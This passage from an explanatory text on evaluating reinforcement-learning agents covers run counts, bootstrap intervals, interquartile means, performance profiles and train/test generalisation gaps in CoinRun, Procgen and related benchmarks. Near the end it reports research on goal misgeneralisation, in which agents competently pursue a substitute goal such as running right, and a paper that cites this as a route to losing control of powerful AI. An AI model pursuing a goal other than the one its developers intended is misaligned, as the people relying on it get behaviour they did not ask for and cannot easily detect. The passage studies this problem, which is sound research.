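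Even five runs can take a lot of computing on larger tasks. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and most papers use between three and ten runs. Faster simulators make more runs practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present robot tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor, in which the agent must earn reward while keeping penalties, for example for touching hazards, below a limit. The speed allowed them to train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps.

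They then measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrows with more runs. Averaged over tasks, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Much of this narrowing would occur with any data, because an interval based on the t distribution extends 9.0 sample standard deviations to each side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

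Tomilin and colleagues consider the gain beyond five seeds small on most tasks, but they use ten in their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width is about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks but still about 30% on the three hardest, where an agent occasionally learns nothing useful. The right number of seeds therefore depends on the task.

A narrow interval from a few runs may also be due to chance. On two of the eight tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 seeds did, because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. If an algorithm fails in one run out of ten, the chance that five runs include no failure is $0.9^5$, or 59%. An interval calculated from five similar successes would not reflect the risk of failure.

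### The median score on Atari 100k

A benchmark with many tasks offers more data, but the experimenter must combine the results into one score. Agarwal and colleagues examined this step using the 13,000 agents from their Atari 100k study, 100 for each game and algorithm. Earlier papers on the benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. The algorithms were DER, CURL, OTR, DrQ and SPR. OTR is another variant of Rainbow, DrQ trains on slightly shifted copies of its images, and SPR also learns to predict its own later internal representations.

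Raw scores differ widely between games, so researchers normalise them so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Papers then usually averaged the runs of each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. They avoided the mean because a single game can dominate it. In a larger Atari benchmark of 55 games, for example, two algorithms have normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. One such score adds more than 0.9 to the mean, while playing every game at human level would give a mean of 1.

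To see what smaller studies would have found, Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew between 3 and 100 runs at random from their 100 and calculated the median each time. The results varied so much that published medians were often far too high or too low. DER, for instance, may well be better than OTR, although its published median is lower.

The median of noisy averages is also biased, so results from different seeds do not centre on the true value. Take three games with true average scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, whose median is 0.5. Suppose the first and last games score the same in every run, while the middle game scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one run per game, the median is 0.1 if the middle game scores 0 and 0.6 if it scores 1, so it averages 0.35. With five runs per game it averages about 0.46, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of runs grows. The bias can also be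 upward. If the other two games scored 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the median with one run per game would average 0.65.

On Atari 100k, this bias made SPR's expected median score differ by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a version of DrQ. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it does not cancel out in a comparison between algorithms.

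Agarwal and colleagues found that reasonably stable medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the common rule of thumb of 20 or 30. When they artificially raised the scores of one group of SPR runs by 25%, they needed 25 runs per game to detect the improvement reliably from the medians, and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Even with 100 runs in each group and no change to the scores, the two medians could differ by 20%.

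### Stratified bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

Few research groups have the compute for 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for methods that make better use of three to ten runs. They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number, and calculating it with a *stratified bootstrap*. For $N$ runs on each of $M$ games, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each game separately, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, putting each score back before the next draw. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
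2. Calculate the summary of interest, such as the median, from the $M \times N$ scores drawn.
3. Repeat these two steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means every resample contains the same number of scores from each game, so an easy game cannot appear more often than a hard one by chance.

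To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 runs of DER per game, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs from them, and checked how often the interval contained the value from all 200. With ten runs per game, this happened about as often as it should. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were comparing scores on a single task. The stratified version uses 260 scores when there are 26 games with ten runs each.

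Agarwal and colleagues also propose replacing the median with the *interquartile mean* (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. Pool the scores of all runs in all games, $K = MN$ in total, and sort them so that $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$. With $g = \lfloor K/4 \rfloor$, a quarter of $K$ rounded down,

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K - 2g}\sum_{k=g+1}^{K-g} x_{(k)}.$$

For 26 games with ten runs each, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and averages the other 130. The median over games depends on the actual scores of at most two games, and it stays the same even if the algorithm scores zero in nearly half the games, whereas the IQM falls sharply. The IQM also has much narrower confidence intervals than the median on Atari 100k, and it needs far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

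But the IQM can hide complete failure in the hardest games. It drops the lowest quarter of runs pooled from all games, and that quarter may include every run of the hardest ones. An algorithm could fail completely in six of the 26 games (23%) and have the same IQM as if it had merely scored low in them.

### One failed run in ten

Suppose nine of an algorithm's ten runs on a task score 0.9 and one scores 0. The median and IQM are both 0.9, so neither shows that a run failed. The mean is 0.81, but it would be the same if all ten runs had scored 0.81.

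A bootstrap interval may not help either. The median of a resample drops below 0.9 only if the failed run appears at least five times in ten draws, which happens in 0.16% of resamples. Both ends of the 95% interval for the median are therefore 0.9.

The failure is visible if the experimenter plots the individual curves or a *performance profile*. The profile shows, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that score above it:

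$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For algorithm A, the profile is at 0.9 for every threshold from 0 up to 0.9, where it drops to zero. One run in ten thus fails to exceed even the lowest threshold.

The profile also gives the median and mean scores. The median is the score at which the profile crosses 0.5, and if no score is negative, the mean is the area under the profile, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A single run can move the profile by at most $1/(MN)$ at any threshold, however extreme its score.

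Now suppose that algorithm B scores 0.85 in all ten runs. B has the higher mean, but A has the higher median and IQM. Their profiles cross, with B ahead at thresholds below 0.85 and A ahead between 0.85 and 0.9. The profiles of real algorithms can cross too. In the larger Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, which learns a distribution of possible returns, seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human level and worse at lower thresholds.

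When the profiles cross, we can also calculate how often a run of A beats a run of B. This *probability of improvement* is 90% in our example, but it doesn't measure how much A loses by in the other 10%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for published claims on the Procgen games. Several reported improvements were only 50 to 70% likely on a randomly chosen game, and one was only 40 to 50% likely.

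### What the shaded band would look like

We can use algorithm A to compare the usual meanings of the shaded band. Let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of $n$ runs and $s$ their standard deviation, here 0.285. The last column assumes 100 runs with the same share of failures.

| Band | Calculation | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $\bar{x} \pm s$ | 0.53 to 1.09 | 0.54 to 1.08 |
| Standard error | $\bar{x} \pm s/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.72 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
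| 95% confidence interval of the mean | $\bar{x} \pm t_n\, s/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.61 to 1.01 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Tolerance interval | lowest to highest run | 0 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 |

The factor $t_n$ comes from the t distribution and is 2.26 for ten runs and 1.98 for 100. With 100 runs, the standard error is small and the confidence interval is narrow, although one agent in ten still fails.

The standard deviation band also excludes the failed runs, and it extends above 1.0, a score that no run achieved. In general, if every run either succeeds with the same score or scores 0, the band of one standard deviation around the mean excludes 0 whenever fewer than half of the runs fail.

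Tanaka and Mahmood found such a case in a pendulum swing-up task, where 30% of the PPO runs failed and all the failed runs lay outside the band. They also tested the scores on each of their PPO and SAC tasks, and only about 32% of the tasks had scores compatible with a normal distribution, for which the standard deviation is a good summary.

A tolerance interval includes the failed run, but it needs a lot of data. With ten runs, the experimenter can be only 26% confident that the range from lowest to highest contains at least 90% of possible agents. For 95% confidence, the experimenter needs 46 runs.

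Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a plot that requires no such calculation. They draw every run as a faint line and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. With only five or ten runs, these percentiles are unreliable, but a reader can still see every curve.

### When to leave out the extremes

Trimming is reasonable when comparing the typical performance of two algorithms with few runs. One exceptionally good or bad run can then change the ranking, and repeating the experiment might well reverse it. The IQM reduces this risk. Sometimes the choice of summary hardly matters. In Tanaka and Mahmood's five Atari games, the near-worst runs of Rainbow beat the near-best runs of DQN, so any sensible summary puts Rainbow ahead despite the large spread.

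A trimmed score is the wrong measure of reliability because trimming removes the worst runs. Someone who trains algorithm A once has a 10% chance of getting an agent that doesn't work, even though the IQM is 0.9. Better measures are the share of failed runs, a low percentile of the scores, or the average shortfall below a required score, which Agarwal and colleagues call the *optimality gap*. With a required score of 1, the gap is 0.19 for A and 0.15 for B, so B is more reliable by this measure.

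Excluding failed runs before calculating anything is harder to justify. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers commonly exclude poor performers because the researchers have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning experimenters rarely have a comparable explanation for a failed run, which may be a normal result of the algorithm.

The number of failed runs matters less to a developer who can train ten agents, test them all and keep a good one, since the failures then waste only computing time. This requires a test that can identify the bad agents. Return on the training levels may not be enough, because agents with the same return there may perform quite differently on other levels.

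## What does the difference between training and test curves show?

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of neural network on CoinRun, using 500 levels for each kind. By the end of training, agents with the first network collected the coin in 97.9% of the training levels and agents with the second in 99.2%, which gives little reason to prefer either. On levels the agents had not seen, those with the first network scored 70.5% and those with the second 80.3%.

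### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, monsters and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The episode ends without a reward if the character touches an obstacle or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. A program builds each level from a seed, so experimenters can make as many training and test levels as they like.

Cobbe and colleagues prepared eight training sets of different sizes and added a ninth condition in which every episode took place in a new level. They trained all agents with PPO for 256 million steps. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved.

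| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For both networks, the agents trained on only 100 levels have the best training score and the worst test score. Anyone who chose between these agents by their training curves would therefore pick the ones that do worst in testing.

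A rough calculation suggests why. The agents that played a new level every episode went through about 2 million levels. If the other agents played about as many episodes, they had 20,000 attempts at each level in a set of 100, but only 125 at each level in a set of 16,000. After 20,000 attempts, an agent can have learned what to do at every spot in a level, even if the right action there works only in that level. With many levels and few attempts at each, it gains more from learning rules that work across levels.

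In the last row, each level is new when the agent meets it, so the training curve is also a test curve for the same distribution. The two scores agree to within a percentage point. Cobbe and colleagues still prefer a fixed training set for measuring generalisation, because well-chosen settings may make an agent learn faster from unlimited levels without helping it generalise from a limited number.

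### How many levels an agent needs

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game and the network. With the deeper network, 4,000 CoinRun levels were enough to bring the gap below two percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents in mazes of up to 25 squares a side, where an agent sees only the squares around it. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, and 64,000 mazes were needed to bring it below one point.

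Procgen extends this kind of measurement to 16 games, in which a program generates the layout, the appearance of objects and backgrounds, and when and where enemies appear. For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, using four seeds. They tested the agents on the full distribution of levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse in the test than in training, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

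One such run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so few researchers could repeat the whole experiment for every new method. The Procgen paper therefore recommends a standard test with 500 training levels, close to where agents begin to generalise. This makes methods easy to compare, but the gap it measures is specific to 500 levels. A developer whose generator can supply 100,000 levels need not expect a gap of that size.

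### A fixed sequence of levels

Another Procgen experiment shows how misleading a training curve can be when the agent sees very few levels. Every episode used the same sequence of levels, starting from the first. The agent moved to the next level each time it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed. The sequence had no fixed end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

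Atari games work roughly this way, since a player has to get through the opening screens to see the later ones. As the agent improves, it collects rewards from more levels before it fails, so the return also rises. In most of the 16 games, the training curves rose and the agents became competent at the first several levels.

For the test, Cobbe and colleagues only replaced the fixed sequence of levels with a random one. The agents' returns were so low that the researchers concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the distribution of levels. The agents must have learned which actions work in particular images without learning the underlying skill. They can't have learned a series of button presses to repeat blindly, because they had no memory and chose each action from the current image.

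The setup also concentrates practice on the opening levels. An agent that completes each level with probability 0.8 plays five levels per episode on average. About two thirds of the levels it plays are among the first five in the sequence, and only about 1% come after the 20th. Its effective training set is thus much smaller than the main experiment's smallest set, which has 100 levels.

### When the two curves move apart

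If both curves rise by the same amount, what the agent is learning also works on unseen levels. The more usual difficulty is to interpret a gap that grows during training. Since training return equals test return plus the gap, any gain splits into two parts:

$$\Delta J_{\text{train}} = \Delta J_{\text{test}} + \Delta\,\text{gap}.$$

Suppose the mouse's return rises from 0.60 to 0.90 in the training mazes and from 0.55 to 0.70 in the test mazes. The gap has widened from 0.05 to 0.20, but the mouse has also improved in mazes it has never seen. Half of the training gain carried over, so the wider gap is no reason to stop training. If the test return had stayed at 0.55, the entire gain would have been specific to the training mazes, and more training of this kind would not improve return on the test distribution.

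Suppose the training return rises further to 0.95 while the test return falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Training has started to harm performance in new mazes, perhaps because the mouse now relies on remembered routes instead of searching. An earlier checkpoint would be better for new mazes, even though its training return is lower.

A fall in the test curve may be due to chance, however. With 256 test mazes per evaluation, the standard error of the difference between 0.70 and 0.60 is about 0.04. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large in a single comparison, but it might well produce one somewhere along a curve with 50 points. To check, the experimenter can run both checkpoints on the same large set of new mazes and see whether the fall recurs in other runs. If the training curve falls at the same time, an ordinary collapse of the policy is a better explanation than memorised routes.

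The final scores in the CoinRun table can't show such a decline. An agent with a test score of 66.8% may have improved gradually to that level, or may have scored higher halfway through training. Telling these cases apart requires test scores from many checkpoints.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test return partly selects for luck, as with any curve. Experimenters who have a level generator can easily report the chosen checkpoint's score on a second set of unseen levels.

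### A small gap between two poor scores

In some Procgen games, the gap at 500 levels is small only because agents do badly on both the training and test sets. To recognise these cases, we need to know what counts as a poor score, which is often not zero. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents whose view of the game was blanked out, and used their return as the lower end of the scale for each game. These agents earn about 4 of 10 possible points in the harder version of the maze game, and 5 of 10 in CoinRun.

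They then convert each return $R$ to

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the return of the blind agent and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return or an estimate of it. If a mouse earns 5.2 points in training and 4.6 in the test, the normalised returns are 0.2 and 0.1. The mouse has a small gap because it has hardly learned to use its eyes.

A method can also narrow the gap by making the training score worse, for example by adding noise that spoils the agent's play in familiar mazes but doesn't help it in new ones. This is another reason to put the test return first and to compare it with a blind or random agent's.

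### Training return that improves with more levels

In supervised learning, training performance usually declines as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. The three-layer network's results in the CoinRun table mostly follow this pattern. In many Procgen games, though, the training return begins to improve once the training set is large enough.

The clearest figures come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game from the earlier CoinRun study. The agent has to explore a larger level and collect several coins from its platforms, with a bonus for finding them all. The table shows the average return after 2 billion steps, over three runs.

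| Training levels | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| New level every episode | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Two opposing effects can explain the dip in the middle of the training curve. An agent trained on 100 levels earns a high training return by memorising them. Memorising works less well as the set grows, so the return falls. Meanwhile, the agent learns more skills that carry over between levels, and beyond about 1,600 levels these more than make up for the loss. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, because a large set contains many easy levels on which the agent can learn skills it needs for the difficult ones.

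An experiment in the Procgen paper supports this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the average return was still zero in all eight, because the agent almost never found a reward by chance. PPO makes good progress when it trains on many levels.

The CoinRun-Platforms agents had not finished learning after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, they took about 6 billion steps to level off, at a return of about 20. So the column of training returns also partly measures how fast agents learn from each set, and more training could change its shape.

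In these results, a high training return can accompany either a low or a high test return. The training curves for the two ends of the table would finish at almost the same height, but agents trained on 100 levels earned 14.0 in training and 2.2 in the test, while those trained on 102,400 levels earned 13.8 in both.

### Have the gaps narrowed since?

Cobbe and colleagues trained the deeper network on 500 CoinRun levels and tried to improve the test score without adding levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, rescaled the signals inside it, or covered parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Each method improved the test score, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which may mean that they address the same weakness.

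Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of them, although training took longer. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones worked about as well as rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable. The benefit may not carry over to other games. Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments by other researchers in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorisation, and they expect randomness to help less where the environment is already random.

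Later methods have raised scores on CoinRun and Procgen further. Kirk and colleagues list five that alter the agent's images or mix its training data, and report that they improve both training and test performance. The gaps may not have narrowed, though, because a method that adds 0.1 to both returns leaves the gap unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the probability of improvement and found that some of the claimed gains on Procgen are uncertain. On this evidence, test scores have risen since 2020, but we don't know how much of the original gaps is left.

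Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, had agents imitate recorded episodes before or during reinforcement learning. In two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, the variety of levels in the recordings mattered more than the quality of play. This agrees with the results for larger training sets, where agents also benefit from seeing more levels.

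### Conditions outside the training range

The test levels discussed so far come from the same generator as the training levels. A seed-based generator makes this kind of test easy to set up, but it doesn't let the experimenter choose what is new about a level. If an agent fails in a Procgen test level, the cause might be an unfamiliar background, a wider chasm or a new arrangement of enemies. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks should combine random generation with settings the experimenter can control.

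With such control, researchers can test interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation separately. In an example from the survey, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test level with both values at 0.5 is then a new combination, although each value lies within its training range. If a paper lists only the range of each setting, readers can't tell which combinations occurred in training, so the test can look more familiar than it was.

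Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by difficulty. They expect agents to cope best with values between those seen in training, such as a new friction coefficient within the training range. New combinations that involve categories, such as a known type of object in a new kind of room, should be harder. Quantities outside their training range should be harder still, and a category that never occurred in training should be hardest.

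Their survey covers 55 environments. The starting situation or layout varies in 42 of them, appearance in 29, the reward or task in 20 and the physics in 19. Many environments vary several of these. Layouts and colours often vary partly because they are easier to change than the workings of a simulator. The table describes some of the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Setting | What varies |
|---|---|---|
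| Procgen | 16 arcade-style games | Layout and appearance, both set by a seed |
| MiniGrid | Rooms and corridors on a grid | Layout, starting position, positions and colours of objects |
| Obstacle Tower | Three-dimensional video game | Layout, set by a seed, and appearance, which the experimenter can control |
| Distracting Control Suite | Simulated bodies seen through a camera | Mainly appearance, such as colours and camera angle |
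| CARL | Modified versions of standard tasks | Mainly physics, such as gravity, mass and friction |
| Meta-World | 50 tasks for a robot arm | Task, goal and positions of objects |
| CausalWorld | Robot control in three dimensions | Layout, appearance, physics and task |

A good test score under one kind of change is weak evidence of how an agent will perform under another. An agent that ignores a distracting background may still fail when gravity changes.

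### Three scores for each agent

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, a set of simulated control tasks that separates new levels inside the training range from levels outside it. In many of the tasks, a motor command has its normal effect in some levels and the opposite effect in others. No compromise between the policies for these two kinds of level would work, because pushing left half as hard is useless when the agent should push right.

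In the pole-balancing task, for example, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole is between 0.3 and 0.85 units long in training, and the motor may or may not be reversed. The experimenters draw three sets of 20 levels:

- The training set has poles within this range.
- The inside-range set has new pole lengths from the same range.
- The outside-range set has poles of 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.85 to 2.0 units.

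Normal and reversed motors occur in all three sets, so "outside" refers only to the pole. After training, each agent plays ten evaluation episodes in every level. With ten seeds, each method's score on one set is based on 2,000 episodes. Benad and colleagues scale each task's returns to a range of 0 to 1 and combine them with the interquartile mean.

The table gives results over all tasks for five of the eight methods tested in the paper. Domain randomisation trains one policy on varied levels without identifying the current level. "Known level" gives the policy the level's settings, such as the pole length, as extra input. The decision adapter also receives these settings, but uses them to generate part of the policy's weights. Amago uses a memory of what has happened so far. DMA*-SH, the paper's own method, estimates the settings from the agent's recent movements and uses that estimate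 to generate weights.

| Method | Training | Inside range | Outside range | Training minus outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA*-SH | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Decision adapter | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Known level | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Amago | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Every method performs practically as well on new levels inside the range as on the training levels, although 20 training levels is very few by the standards of CoinRun. This is probably because these levels differ in only two settings, one of which often has just two possible values, so 20 levels cover the range quite well. A CoinRun level is a series of obstacles, which can be arranged in far more ways.

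Domain randomisation has the smallest gap and the lowest score in every column. On the tasks with reversed or swapped controls and similar conflicts, its gap shrinks to 0.07, with a score of 0.44 in training and 0.37 outside the training range. It fails in both training and the test because one policy can't suit both kinds of motor.

The outside-range score can also show a difference between methods that score about the same on the other two sets. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity is between 8 and 12 in training. In the outside-range set, it is either between 1 and 8 or between 12 and 20, and there are also shorter and longer strings. The known-level method scores 976 out of 1,000 in training and DMA*-SH scores 975, and both score 976 inside the range. Outside the range, the known-level method scores 821, while DMA*-SH, the best method overall, scores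 only 719.

Such a drop can occur even when the policy generalises well, because some outside-range levels may be harder for any agent. For instance, the motors may be too weak for the stronger gravity. To distinguish poor generalisation from harder levels, an experimenter could train another agent directly on the outside-range levels. If the new agent also scores 719, the levels or the learning algorithm limit the score, and training on other levels did not lower the original agent's score.

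On the tasks where a single policy can do well everywhere, the score for domain randomisation drops from 0.79 to 0.55 outside the training range. This is a large loss, but the agents keep a good part of their score. Kirk and colleagues thought it unlikely that standard methods would generalise outside this range at all, which seems too pessimistic for moderate changes in physics, though it may still hold for categories that an agent has never seen.

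### How far outside is an unfamiliar level?

A new level can be familiar or unfamiliar depending on what the agent observes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, studied agents that learn a *world model*, a network or table that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. They trained each model in one room of a four-room building and tested it in the other rooms without further learning. Each action had the same effect in every room.

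When the model received the agent's coordinates, its prediction errors grew in the other rooms, especially at positions far from the training range. The errors stayed much more stable when it received the distances to nearby obstacles, and combining both inputs gave results in between. If the training room covers coordinates 1 to 7 and the next room 9 to 15, a model that uses coordinates must extrapolate at every position in the next room, while the distances there may all be similar to those in the training data.

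The rooms also differ in layout, and coordinates alone can't reveal a wall in a new place, so some errors with coordinates were unavoidable. Mesbah and Wu measured the accuracy of predictions and report each error as $\log_{10}(E/E_{\text{train}})$, so a value of 1 means ten times the average error in the training room. Accuracy need not translate directly into return, because an agent with a poor model might still reach its goal if the errors concern places it doesn't visit.

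If we know how the physics changes with a setting, it is possible to prepare an agent for conditions it has never experienced. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train on a single level with setting $c_0$, for example one friction coefficient. For every recorded step, they calculate approximately where the agent would have ended up with a different setting $c$:

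$$s'_c \approx s'_{c_0} + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0).$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the step, and the derivative comes from the known equations of motion. The agent then learns from these calculated steps as well as the real ones. Chapman and colleagues report that an agent trained this way generalises about as well as one trained with domain randomisation, which needs real experience with many settings.

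They also prove that, for a given policy and sufficiently smooth physics, the error in the estimated returns grows at most with the square of $c - c_0$, so doubling the distance from the training condition can make the bound four times as large. A good test score just outside the range is therefore some evidence about conditions slightly further away, but that evidence weakens quickly with distance. The guarantee does not apply to a reversed motor, because the setting jumps from +1 to −1 and the derivative at one value gives no information about the other.

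### What one average over test levels leaves out

All the test scores above are averages over levels, so different agents can have the same score. The CoinRun generator picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. A test score of 80% could come from an agent that solves 80% of the levels at each difficulty, or from one that solves 100%, 95% and 45%, from easiest to hardest. The second agent is better on easy levels and worse on hard ones. Plotting a separate curve for each difficulty would show this difference without any extra episodes.

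Likewise, an agent that balances the pole perfectly with a normal motor and fails completely with a reversed one has the same average score as an agent that gets half the maximum score with both. A developer could safely use the first agent on machines known to have normal motors, but the second may have no good use.

Benad and colleagues therefore also plot the return for each level. In one of their tasks, the agent has to keep a quantity $x$ near zero with actions $a$ that change it at the rate $c_1 a + c_2 a^2$. Both coefficients lie between −5 and 5 in training and have absolute values between 5 and 10 in the outside-range set. The known-level method scores 180 out of 200 in training and 126 outside the range. The separate plots show that it does especially badly at extreme values of one coefficient, whether positive or negative. Researchers can use this to improve the method, for example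 by adding such values to the training set, but they couldn't learn it from the average of 126 alone.

Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. According to the paper's abstract, DMA*-SH outperforms domain randomisation by 58.1% on the outside-range levels (0.68 against 0.43). The advantage is 97.3% on tasks with conflicting controls but only 7.3% on tasks where one policy can suit all levels, so the overall figure depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks.

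Researchers also can't tell from the average return what a successful agent was trying to do. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that looks for coins and one that just runs right can earn the same return in every test level. Researchers could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

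## How can a high average return hide failures in rare cases?

Suppose the coin is away from the end of the level in one out of every hundred training levels. An agent that just runs right loses at most 1% of the available reward, and its training curve looks almost the same as that of an agent that looks for coins. The difference matters if coins can be anywhere after training.

### The arithmetic of rare levels

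As in the cheese experiment, the training curve estimates a weighted average. With a share $\alpha$ of rare levels, it is

$$J = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{common}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{rare}}.$$

If rare levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, failing all of them lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$ times the return available there. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and an agent solves 95% of the common levels. Its average is 0.95 if it also solves 95% of the rare levels, and 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 if it solves none of them.

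An evaluation of 256 episodes can't reliably detect this drop of about 0.01, because its standard error is about 0.015. On average, only two or three of the 256 episodes use rare levels, and there is an 8% chance that none do. The difference between the agents is clear when the test includes more levels of the rare kind. The failing agent scores 0.475 if they make up half of the test and 0 if they make up all of it, while the other agent scores 0.95 in every case.

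Even an exact average of 0.9405 could come from an agent that solves 94.05% of both kinds of level. If the highest possible return is 1, the most we can conclude from the average alone is that

$$J_{\text{rare}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-J}{\alpha}.$$

With $J = 0.9405$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the right-hand side is −4.95, so we learn nothing about the rare levels. The average would have to reach 0.995 before we could be sure that the agent solves even half of them.

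The rare levels also have little influence on what the agent learns. PPO and similar methods update the network to increase the average return, in which the rare levels have a weight of only $\alpha$. Once the agent has mastered the common levels, they leave little to improve, so the rare ones matter relatively more. By then, however, the agent may seldom try actions other than its usual ones.

### What happened when the coin moved

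In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still got past the monsters and chasms, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it competently pursues a different goal from the intended one. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a conscious aim. This can happen even when the reward is well chosen. The agents had earned reward only for collecting the coin, as the experimenters intended, but running right had always led them to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,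 2025) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways people could lose control of a powerful AI system even if they had specified its goal perfectly.

An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them, because they often lie in its path. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins, only 3.63 percentage points above the study's baseline. Even that small advantage may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If we set the baseline to 0 and a perfect score to 1, the agent scores about 0.08.

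As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. They also varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. When only 2% of levels had them, the agents went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. The 2% could have changed the average training return by at most 2% of the maximum, so levels that barely affect the curve can still greatly change the agent's behavior.

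Less drastic variation in the coin's position during training can also be enough to teach an agent to find the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

But CoinRun may be an easy case. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in a region around the upper right corner. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere as this region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

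### Levels that distinguish between two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the idea of a rare, revealing level precise. Let $V(p;\ell)$ again be a policy's expected return in a level, here under the intended goal of reaching the cheese, and let $\tilde V(p;\ell)$ be its return under a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls more than $C$ short of the best intended return:

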